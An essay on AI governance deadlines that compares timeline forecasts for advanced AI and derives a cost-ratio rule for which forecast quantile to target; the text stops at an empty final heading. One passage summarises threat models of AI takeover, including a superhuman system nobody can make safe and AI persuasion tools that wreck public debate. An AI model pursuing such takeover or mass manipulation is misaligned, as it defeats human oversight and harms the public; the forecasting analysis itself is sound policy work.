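# Which quantile of an AI timeline forecast should governance deadlines target?

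## What does it mean to tie an AI governance deadline to a forecast?

AI governance means guiding how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, treaties, technical standards and developers' internal rules. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Legislators and safety researchers want certain safeguards working before AI can do most of what skilled people do, but nobody knows when that will be. Forecasters give probabilities spread over decades, while a statute or treaty needs a specific date. Someone therefore has to choose one or more dates from that range, and the choice can move a deadline by years even when everyone accepts the same forecast.

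### Reading a timeline distribution

A forecaster's *timeline distribution* is the set of probabilities they give to each possible arrival date of a stated AI capability, where *arrival* is the moment the capability first exists. The running example is the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts with a group called the AI Futures Project. It concerns what the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, set out the distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

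F(t) is the probability that the capability has arrived by date t. In Kokotajlo's forecast, F reaches 10% in 2027, 27% in 2028, 50% in 2030 and 90% at some date after 2050. A *quantile* is the date at which F reaches a chosen probability, so his tenth percentile is 2027 and his *median*, the 50% point, is 2030. The *early tail* is the range of earliest arrival dates that holds roughly the first 10 to 20% of the probability, and in his forecast it runs into 2028.

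The *mode* is the most likely year, the one in which F climbs fastest. Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, though he thinks there is only a 27% chance that the capability arrives by then.

In a symmetrical bell curve, the mode and the median are the same, and the tenth and ninetieth percentiles are equally far from them. Kokotajlo's curve is steep on the left and has a very long tail on the right, because the capability cannot arrive in the past but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. His tenth percentile is three years before his median, and his ninetieth is more than twenty years after it. The long tail makes his median later than the mode and his ninetieth percentile much later still.

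Another drawback of the mode is that it depends on how finely the calendar is divided. Ord regrouped the same distribution by US presidential term and got 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The peak falls in the current term when the distribution is grouped by year, but in the next term when it is grouped by term. The median is the same either way.

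The mean arrival date is undefined if a forecaster allows even a 1% chance that the capability never arrives, because a mean is computed by multiplying each date by its probability and adding the results, and "never" is not a date. (If "never" is treated as an infinitely distant year, the mean is infinite.) The median is still defined as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%. Even with no chance of "never", the mean depends heavily on guesses about the remote future. For example, if the median is before 2060, moving 5% of the probability from 2060 to 2160 raises the mean by five years but doesn't change the tenth percentile or the median.

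### Why "AGI in four years" is not enough

Kokotajlo's median was about four years away when Ord wrote, and Ord thinks that "four years" would mislead almost everyone who heard it, because they would take it to mean something like three to five years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, puts the median more exactly, in December 2030. Only about 22% of Kokotajlo's probability falls between three and five years from the start of 2026, while about 28% falls earlier and half falls later.

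The phrase also doesn't specify which capability is being forecast. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, can refer to several thresholds, and a single forecaster can give quite different dates for neighbouring ones. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029, about a year before his median for TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

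When someone gives a forecast as a single number, it can be unclear which statistic they mean. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and several co-authors released in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, although his median had moved to 2028 and other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The same post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which presumably means a date near the 20th percentile of arrival dates, since the phrase ranks scenarios by speed. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that one could debate whether the date meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

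In *broad timelines*, the online discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter called the choice of a mode a bit disingenuous and thought 2029 or 2030 would have been fairer. A co-author of the scenario replied that a mode is fine as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Another participant proposed quoting three quantiles (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles) or five, much as American colleges report the range of test scores they accept.

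Kokotajlo's group was open about its forecasts, but newspapers still confused its statistics when it released a new forecasting model in December 2025. Several reported that the forecast had slipped. The AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared the old mode, or most likely year, with Kokotajlo's new median. The Post, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror had all compared the old mode with the new model's output when every parameter is set to its median value. That output is a third statistic, and it can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, while his most likely year seems to have moved by only about one year, from 2027 to 2028. A legislator who read that the forecast had slipped from 2027 to 2030 and postponed a deadline to match would have been reacting partly to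 a change of statistic.

### Arrival, the last moment of influence and the target date

Suppose the statistic and the capability are both clear. An arrival date is still not a deadline, because the chance to affect the outcome may run out earlier. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that planners should care about the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks this could come years before the usual milestones, and he sketches three ways it might happen:

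- A developer has a superhuman system confined in its laboratory, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals are about to build their own with too little time left to convince them of the danger. The outcome is settled even if the takeover itself lasts for years.
- Weaker systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while capabilities outrun safety techniques.
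- AI tools for persuasion wreck public debate to the point where nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

Elections work the same way. A new US president takes office in January, but anyone who wants to influence the choice has to act by election day in November.

The *last moment of influence* is the latest date at which an action can still change the outcome. It differs from one safeguard to the next. A rule about who may train the most powerful models does little once several companies have trained them, whereas a rule about how to share the economic gains might still work some time after arrival. Kokotajlo allows that influence could decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. If so, a planner has no single date to act before and has to decide how much lost influence is tolerable.

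People who speak loosely of "timelines" conflate these dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, Zvi lists half a dozen things people may be counting down to, including the development of a given AI system, its first effects on the physical world, the point of no return and a visible takeover. He also quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction, while others use it to mean a gradual loss of power, which is much milder.

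Ord faced a version of this problem when commenters objected that his threshold, "transformative AI", was vague. He answered in *broad timelines* that he forecasts its arrival mainly to learn the deadline for having an impact, such as the date by which somebody must have solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). A precise threshold, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would be easier to verify but would require a second forecast of how that date relates to the real deadline. This seems right, but it creates a difficulty for lawmakers, who will usually want the precise threshold because courts and regulators have to apply it. Somebody then also has to estimate the time between that threshold and the real deadline.

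The *target date* is the date by which a safeguard must be working. Planners choose this date, but they can only estimate arrival and the last moment of influence. If parliament passes an act on safety testing and the testing laboratory opens two years later, the safeguard meets its target date only if the laboratory opens by that date.

### Counting back to a start date

The *lead time* of a safeguard is the time from the decision to build it until it works. For a law that includes drafting, the passage of the bill, the hiring of a regulator's staff and the months or years that companies need to comply. The calculation is then a subtraction:

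start date = target date − lead time

Suppose a safeguard has a lead time of three years and, for simplicity, that the last moment of influence coincides with arrival. Meeting a target at Kokotajlo's tenth percentile, 2027, required starting in 2024, while meeting one at his median, 2030, requires starting in 2027. If influence runs out a year before arrival, the start dates become 2023 and 2026. Either way, the start date for the tenth percentile had passed before Ord published these figures. A safeguard with a lead time of one year could still be ready in 2027 if work started in 2026.

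The subtraction also works in reverse. Anyone who fixes a start date has thereby picked a quantile, whether or not they meant to. For the three-year safeguard, Kokotajlo's figures give the following:

| Work starts | Safeguard works | Chance that TED-AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2027 | 10% |
| January 2026 | January 2029 | 28% |
| 2027 | 2030 | 50% |
| January 2030 | January 2033 | 63% |
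| January 2034 | January 2037 | 76% |

On these numbers, a government that began work in January 2026 accepted a 28% chance of being too late. Waiting until January 2030 would raise that chance to 63%. Waiting another four years would add only 13 percentage points, because most of the forecast's probability falls before then.

The dates above come from Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which he has since replaced. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which puts his near the middle of 2029. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their median is therefore somewhere near the end of 2027. To be ready by the median date, a three-year safeguard would have to start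 in late 2027 under the January forecast, in mid-2026 under the April one and around the end of 2024 under the November one. The early-2026 distribution is still useful for illustration because enough of its points are public to calculate with, but its dates no longer represent the group's view.

Planners have to choose a target date before they can do the subtraction, and they have three options. They could target the median, which is 2030 in the running example, by which time the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. They could target the early tail, say the tenth percentile in 2027, and accept a one-in-ten chance that the safeguard comes too late. Or they could set several dates, with some safeguards due in 2027 and others in 2030 or later.

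## Which dates do current forecasts give, and how firm is the early tail?

A planner who picks one of the three options still has to decide whose forecast to apply it to. Kokotajlo's is among the earliest, and a panel of experts would give a median about twenty years later. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some is because the forecasters have different capabilities in mind.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Lifland forecast TED-AI. Ord, in the Forethought essay, forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI risk at Redwood Research, forecasts the full automation of AI research and development. In 2026 he gave it roughly a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

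Other forecasts pool the answers of many people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would *agree* that such a system exists, which could be later than the date it first exists.

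The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first general AI system. The Metaculus medians below come from its July 2026 question list.

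| Forecaster | Capability | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | TED-AI | 10%: 2027 | December 2030 | 90%: after 2050 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | TED-AI | – | January 2035 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody deliberately slows progress much | – | around the end of 2027 | – |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25%: about late 2028 | about 2031 | – |
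| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 10%: about 2029 | 2038 | 90%: about 2126 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | – | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | – | October 2032 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 25%: 2039 | 2050 | 75%: 2065 |
| The same experts, overall | AGI | 25%: about 2042 | about 2057 | no 90% date before 2100 |
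| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 10%: 2027 | 2047 | – |
| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | Full automation of labor | 10%: 2037 | 2116 | – |

Ord's early and late dates and both of Greenblatt's are counted from 2026, because the two forecasters gave them as numbers of years. The AI Impacts survey is by far the oldest forecast here.

### How a chance of "never" moves the quantiles

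The expert panel has two rows because its median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert at the Forecasting Research Institute gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%.

In general, let n be the chance that the capability does not arrive in the period at all, and let C(t) be the chance that it has arrived by date t, assuming that it arrives at some point in the period. Then the overall chance is

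F(t) = (1 − n) × C(t)

To find the overall date for a probability q, the planner looks up the conditional date for q / (1 − n), where n is the chance of "never". With n at 20%, the overall median is the conditional 62.5% date. A straight line between the panel's published quantiles puts that at about 2057, seven years later than the headline. The lower quartile moves by about three years, from 2039 to about 2042. The overall tenth percentile is the conditional 12.5% date, which is probably later by a couple of years at most. There is no ninetieth percentile before 2100, because the total probability by then is only 80%. A planner can therefore more or less ignore the chance of "never" when targeting the early tail, but not when targeting the median.

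These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year. Suppose one panellist gives an 80% chance of AGI this century and a median arrival year of 2035 if it does arrive by then. A second gives 95% and 2050, and a third gives 60% and 2080. The median probability is 80% and the median year is 2050, which implies a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). But the second panellist's answers imply a 47.5% chance by 2050, and that would be the panel's median if the first panellist's chance by 2050 is higher.

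A forecast can also leave out the possibility that governments slow AI down. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as technically feasible. Someone who sees a 20% chance that a deliberate slowdown pushes arrival far into the future can multiply the group's probabilities by 0.8, which turns its 50% date into a 40% date. However, anyone setting the deadline for the slowdown itself should probably use the unadjusted forecast, since they need to know how long they have if nobody acts.

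### Forecasters disagree less about early dates than about medians

The panel gives no tenth percentile, but we can compare the dates by which forecasters see a 20% chance. In January, Kokotajlo's date was 2027 or 2028. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so his date is about 2031. The panel's date is 2039, its conditional lower quartile. These dates span about eleven years, while the medians (the end of 2030, 2038 and about 2057) span about twenty-seven.

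Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their January medians for TED-AI were four years apart, but their tenth percentiles for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, were 2027 and 2028. They work with the same model and discuss the same evidence, so it is a little surprising that their medians have stayed so far apart. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away and that the two had still not converged. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

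The choice of forecaster can still matter more than the choice of quantile. Kokotajlo's January median was three or four years after his tenth percentile, but Ord's median is about eight years after Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's April median, in mid-2029, is roughly Ord's tenth percentile. Two legislators could therefore both write 2029 into a bill, one planning for Kokotajlo's median and the other for Ord's early tail.

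A planner can pool forecasts instead of choosing one forecaster. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that persistent disagreement among well-informed people should make everyone's distribution broad, and he thinks one could do a lot worse than a mixture of a few experts' forecasts. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to Kokotajlo's January forecast, Ord's and the panel's. Kokotajlo's forecast reaches 30% in early 2029, which brings the pooled chance to 10% even if the other two are still at zero, so the pooled tenth percentile cannot be later than that. If Kokotajlo's forecast gets a weight of only one tenth, it cannot produce a 10% pooled chance by itself until it gives a 100% chance that TED-AI has arrived, and the early tail depends mainly on the others. The planner therefore still has to decide how much weight to give the earliest forecaster, and the pooled early tail depends heavily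 on that choice.

### How far the dates moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project has published a history of its forecasters' medians. Kokotajlo's was perhaps 2070 in 2018 (the group inferred this from a forecast he made on Metaculus) and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. It stayed there until February 2025, when it began moving later, eventually reaching the end of 2030. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by November. The April 2026 update moved both medians earlier.

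Many other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published medians of 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster who revised their median moved it earlier.

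Forecasts moved later in 2025 partly because of how AI was progressing and partly because the forecasting models changed. Kokotajlo cited an argument about the gap between benchmark scores and real work, and probably also slower gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected smaller speedups to AI research before that point.

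The change in 2026 came mostly from coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming projects on their own. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls finishing a video on why timelines had lengthened just as programmers were discovering how good these agents had become. The AI Futures Project drew on measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The second change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and another forecaster could reasonably have made a smaller change.

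A simple calculation that the AI Futures Project published in August shows how sensitive these dates are. It estimates when the automated coder, an earlier milestone than TED-AI, will arrive. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a five-month doubling time for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

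Other defensible inputs give quite different dates. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, and Kokotajlo's group derived a doubling time of three and a half months from the company's surveys. Those numbers bring the date forward to about mid-2027. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. Combined with his five-month doubling time, it gives a date in spring 2030. Much of the early tail therefore depends on how far a forecaster trusts programmers' reports of their own productivity, which Kokotajlo's group thinks are probably biased upwards.

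The group was somewhat reassured that three methods, using uplift, revenue and METR's task lengths, gave similar dates. Their agreement is some evidence, but the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the group, thought the combined model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

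The early tail has changed a lot. In January Kokotajlo gave TED-AI at most a 27% chance of arriving before 2028, but by November his group's median date was roughly the end of 2027. Some of the change may come from the new assumption that nobody slows progress.

The January forecast may still have been sound. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and is well calibrated, so that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. In cases where their estimate later climbs to 50%, the event should happen about half the time. Since it happens in only 10% of cases overall, the estimate can climb that far in at most 20% of them. For an estimate that starts at 27%, the limit is 54%. A planner who adopts a tenth-percentile deadline should therefore allow for up to a one-in-five chance that the date will later become the forecaster's median, even if the forecaster is excellent.

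A well-calibrated forecaster, however, should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any change they expect should already be in their current forecast. FutureSearch's author raises this point but admits to having a feeling about which way their next revision will go. Other forecasters are unsure of their current numbers. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided, after a closer look at their own numbers, that they were close to Lifland's.

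### Can anyone check a 10% estimate?

Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 1%. The first then gives a 90% chance that it won't arrive by that date, and the second gives 99%. If it doesn't arrive, someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should favour the second by only about 52 to 48. Arrival would favour the first by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late for planning.

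Checking calibration requires many separate forecasts, to see how often events called 10% likely happen. TED-AI will arrive at most once, and forecasts of whether it arrives by 2027, 2028 and 2029 do not count as three separate tests, because the same mistake would affect all of them. Even so, Ord writes in the Forethought essay that he expects some people to treat those who worried about early AI as discredited when 2027 passes without incident, even though *AI 2027* never claimed confidence in that year.

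There are better records for short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
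| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group did well on two of the benchmarks, overestimated one and underestimated the other two, and its revenue forecast was about half the true figure. It also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, and the forecasters' reasoning does seem to have been off, but one such event is weak evidence that 30% was too low, for the same reason as before.

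AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited these forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter, and they were not typical. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group was too cautious about revenue, but that doesn't show that advanced AI is closer than most people think, because those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks matter. A planner therefore can't use a good one-year record to decide whose early tail to trust.

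The panel with the later dates has a worse recent record on at least one question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, starting from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, researchers surveyed in 2023 made a similar mistake when they predicted that AI would not manage simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably do so at the time of the survey.

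These misses are a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but we can't infer from them by how much. Wiblin notes that METR's tasks are cleanly specified, and that the people who set the human times were new to the code. Someone who knew the code well might take as little as a tenth of the time on some tasks. METR also has a rule of thumb that, among tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest, which is too unreliable for a company to dismiss its programmers.

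The AI Futures Project has also checked its *AI 2027* scenario against events, and by August 2026 it estimated that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Because the scenario was meant to be fast, this is some support for taking the early tail seriously. But the group was assessing its own forecast, and the dates for the scenario's most dramatic predictions have not yet arrived.

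### The same people give different tails for different definitions

The AI Impacts survey asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence) and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labor). Full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, since machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. But the researchers' combined answers put it ten years later at the tenth percentile (2037 instead of 2027) and 69 years later at the median. AI Impacts put the questions to different groups of participants, so no individual had to give inconsistent answers. Perhaps people thought of priests and judges when asked about occupations and of software when asked about tasks. A ministry that took its deadline from the survey's tenth percentile could gain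 or lose a decade through the choice of question.

Metaculus has a different problem, which is that its definitions might not measure what planners care about. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues for an urgent global pause on the grounds that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2026. A commenter objected that the forecasts behind this number mostly concern poor indicators of AGI. To count as weakly general on Metaculus, a single system has to:

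- pass a "silver"-level Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation
- match humans on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which involves working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

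Colbourn replied that a unified system able to do all of this would have to be general enough to do many other things, including AI research. The commenter answered that a unified system need not be general, because a company could train an existing language model further on the exam, the pronouns and the game, and get a single network that passes those tests but is no better at research. Colbourn accepted the point, but noted that nobody seemed to have done this.

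The commenter seems right that meeting these criteria would not show that a system could automate AI research. A dangerous system could also exist while the Metaculus question on weakly general AI remains open. AI systems were making original contributions to mathematics by mid-2026, yet the question's median was still August 2028, presumably partly because somebody has to run all four tests on one system.

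The commenter suggested forecasting automated AI research directly. Colbourn agreed that the most relevant threshold would be AI that does this research as well as the top staff at AI companies, but he thought the point of no return might pass before anyone could confirm that a system had reached that threshold.

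## How does the cost of being late or early determine the quantile?

A target date can be too late, so that the safeguard starts working only after the capability has arrived, or too early, so that it starts working years before anyone needs it. The ratio between the costs of these two mistakes determines which quantile of the forecast to target.

### Deriving the rule

Let T be the arrival date, which nobody knows in advance, and let d be the target date, which the planner chooses. As before, F(d) is the chance that the capability arrives by date d. (If influence runs out before arrival, T should stand for the last moment of influence, and the rest of the argument is the same.)

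Suppose each year of lateness costs L, for example the harm from a year in which companies run TED-AI and no regulator can test it. Suppose each year of earliness costs E, for example a year of compliance costs and slower research with nothing yet to protect against. L and E can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. A late safeguard costs L × (d − T), and an early one costs E × (T − d).

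Now imagine postponing the target date by one day. With probability F(d) the capability has already arrived, so the postponement adds a day of lateness. With probability 1 − F(d) it has not arrived, and the postponement saves a day of earliness. The expected cost therefore changes, per year of postponement, by

L × F(d) − E × (1 − F(d))

For very early dates F(d) is close to zero, so this is negative and postponing is worthwhile. F(d) rises as the date moves later, until the extra lateness outweighs the saving. The expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

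L × F(d) = E × (1 − F(d))

F(d) = E / (E + L)

Since F never falls, the expected cost has no second low point. The target quantile depends only on the cost ratio, L/E. If a year of lateness costs as much as a year of earliness, the right-hand side is 1/2 and the planner should target the median. If lateness is nine times as costly as earliness, the right-hand side is 1/10 and the target is the 10th percentile. If earliness is three times as costly as lateness, the right-hand side is 3/4 and the target is the 75th percentile.

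The rule also works when the forecaster allows some chance that the capability never arrives. The total expected cost is then infinite, because the costs of being early could accumulate forever, but the planner only needs to compare one date with the next, and the difference in expected cost between them is finite.

### Where the rule comes from

In operations research this is the newsvendor problem. A vendor buys newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a paper costs the vendor 90p and sells for £1. The vendor loses 90p on each unsold copy and misses out on 10p of profit for each missed sale, so the vendor should stock the tenth percentile of demand and expect to sell out on nine days in ten. Setting a target date that falls after AI arrives is like having unsold papers.

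The economist Francis Edgeworth solved a version of the problem in 1888 to find how much cash a bank should hold against unpredictable withdrawals. The modern formulation goes back to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951), which uses "inventory" broadly enough to include reserves of manpower and stand-by devices. A safeguard that has to exist before anyone needs it is fairly similar to a stand-by device.

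*The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008) gives three conditions for the problem: the amount needed is random, someone must choose an amount before learning how much is needed, and the consequences of having too much or too little are known. AI deadlines meet the first two conditions but not the third, because people's estimates of the costs of being early or late differ by large factors.

Statisticians reached the same result by asking which single number a forecaster should report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces the result for unequal linear costs to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and notes that it underlies quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. Managers of electricity grids can use it to decide how much reserve capacity to hold when they don't know how much power the wind will supply. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination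 ability and value* (2015), the best forecast for such a user is the quantile set by their own ratio of costs to losses, so two users with different ratios can both be right to plan for different numbers from the same forecast.

Other cost functions lead to other statistics. The mean is best if the cost grows with the square of the error. The mode is roughly best if all errors are equally bad except very small ones. It is hard to think of a safeguard with costs like that, so the mode seems a poor basis for a deadline, even though it suited the *AI 2027* scenario.

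Gneiting also shows that when forecasters aren't told how their errors will be scored, a well-informed one can do worse than one who always gives the same number. In his simulation, one forecaster knows how a volatile asset price behaves and reports its mean, while a "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, because the best report under that measure is the median, not the mean. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance or asking them for a particular statistic. A ministry that wants a tenth-percentile deadline should therefore ask its advisers for the date by which AI has a 10% chance of arriving.

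### What the rule gives for two forecasts

The table applies the rule to Kokotajlo's January forecast for TED-AI and Ord's forecast for transformative AI. Ord's date for a cost ratio of 3 is interpolated linearly between his 20% and 50% dates.

| Cost ratio (late year / early year) | Quantile | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| 3 | 25% | 2028 | about 2032 |
| 9 | 10% | 2027 | about 2029 |

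Raising the ratio of late to early costs from 1 to 9 moves the target from the median to the tenth percentile, which is three years earlier in Kokotajlo's forecast and nine years earlier in Ord's. The cost ratio therefore matters more when arrival is more uncertain. Suppose lateness is nine times as costly as earliness, but a planner targets the median. With linear interpolation between the published points, this mistake adds the cost of being about six and a half years early (6.5 × E) under Kokotajlo's forecast, and more than eighteen years early under Ord's.

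*The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010) studies how people schedule an activity of uncertain length, such as a drive through traffic. It shows that even with the best possible schedule, the expected outcome depends linearly on the mean and standard deviation of the duration, whatever the shape of the distribution. The same holds for deadlines with linear costs. If a forecast keeps its shape and median but becomes twice as wide, the gap between the median and the tenth percentile doubles, and so does the unavoidable cost of uncertainty.

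With the November forecast from Kokotajlo's group, any cost ratio above 1 gives a target date before about the end of 2027, sooner than anyone could deliver most safeguards. The rule then amounts to "as soon as possible", so the exact ratio makes little difference.

### Planners who are unsure of the ratio

A planner who is unsure about L should average the costs and then compute the quantile, because expected cost is proportional to L. Suppose E is known and L is equally likely to be E or 9E. The average is 5E, so the quantile is 1/6, or about 17%, which is around May 2028 in Kokotajlo's forecast. It is tempting to average the two quantiles instead. That would give 30%, or spring 2029, which is too late because it underweights the case in which mistakes are expensive. (The calculation assumes that L is unrelated to the arrival date.)

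The rule can also be used in reverse, since a planner who accepts a chance q of being late is acting as if the late-to-early cost ratio were (1 − q)/q. Arrow and colleagues observed that earlier writers on inventories had simply picked an acceptable chance of running out, and that any such choice depends on an implicit judgement about the damage a shortage would do. They recommended checking guesses about costs against the probabilities those guesses imply.

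A government that starts the three-year safeguard from the first section in January 2026 (a 28% chance of being late) is acting as if a year of unprotected TED-AI were about 2.6 times as bad as a year of premature regulation. For a start in January 2030 (63%), the ratio is about 0.6. A government that starts in January 2034 is acting as if the year of premature regulation were about three times as bad. Some officials may believe that, but many would probably be surprised that their timetable implies it. In experiments with the newsvendor problem, people tend to order too close to the expected demand whatever the costs are, which gives some reason to expect similar mistakes here.

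### If any lateness is as bad as a lot

This section has so far assumed that every extra year of lateness does the same amount of damage. For some safeguards, though, most of the damage comes as soon as they are late. A treaty on who may train a certain kind of system could be worthless once somebody has trained one, in which case being ten years late is no worse than being a day late.

Commuters face a milder version of this problem when an employer penalises any late arrival. *Travel-Time Uncertainty, Departure Time Choice, and the Cost of the Morning Commute* (1995) includes such a one-time penalty and derives how much earlier a commuter should leave to allow for unpredictable traffic.

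Let K be the single loss from being late at all, and keep E as the cost of each early year. Postponing the target date is now risky only because the capability might arrive during the postponement. Let f(d) be the rate at which F is climbing at date d, in probability per year. The extra risk costs K × f(d) per year, and the saving is E × (1 − F(d)) as before. Setting them equal gives

f(d) / (1 − F(d)) = E / K

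The left-hand side is the *hazard rate*, the chance of arrival in the coming year given that it has not happened yet. If K equals ten years of early costs, the planner can wait while the hazard rate is below 10% per year and should have the safeguard working before the rate rises above that.

Arrow and colleagues have a similar condition for a shop that pays a fixed penalty for running out, but theirs uses f alone because the shop pays to carry its whole stock whatever the demand turns out to be. The early costs of a safeguard stop at arrival, when the safeguard becomes needed, so they have to be multiplied by the chance that arrival has not yet happened.

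### Yearly hazards in the running example

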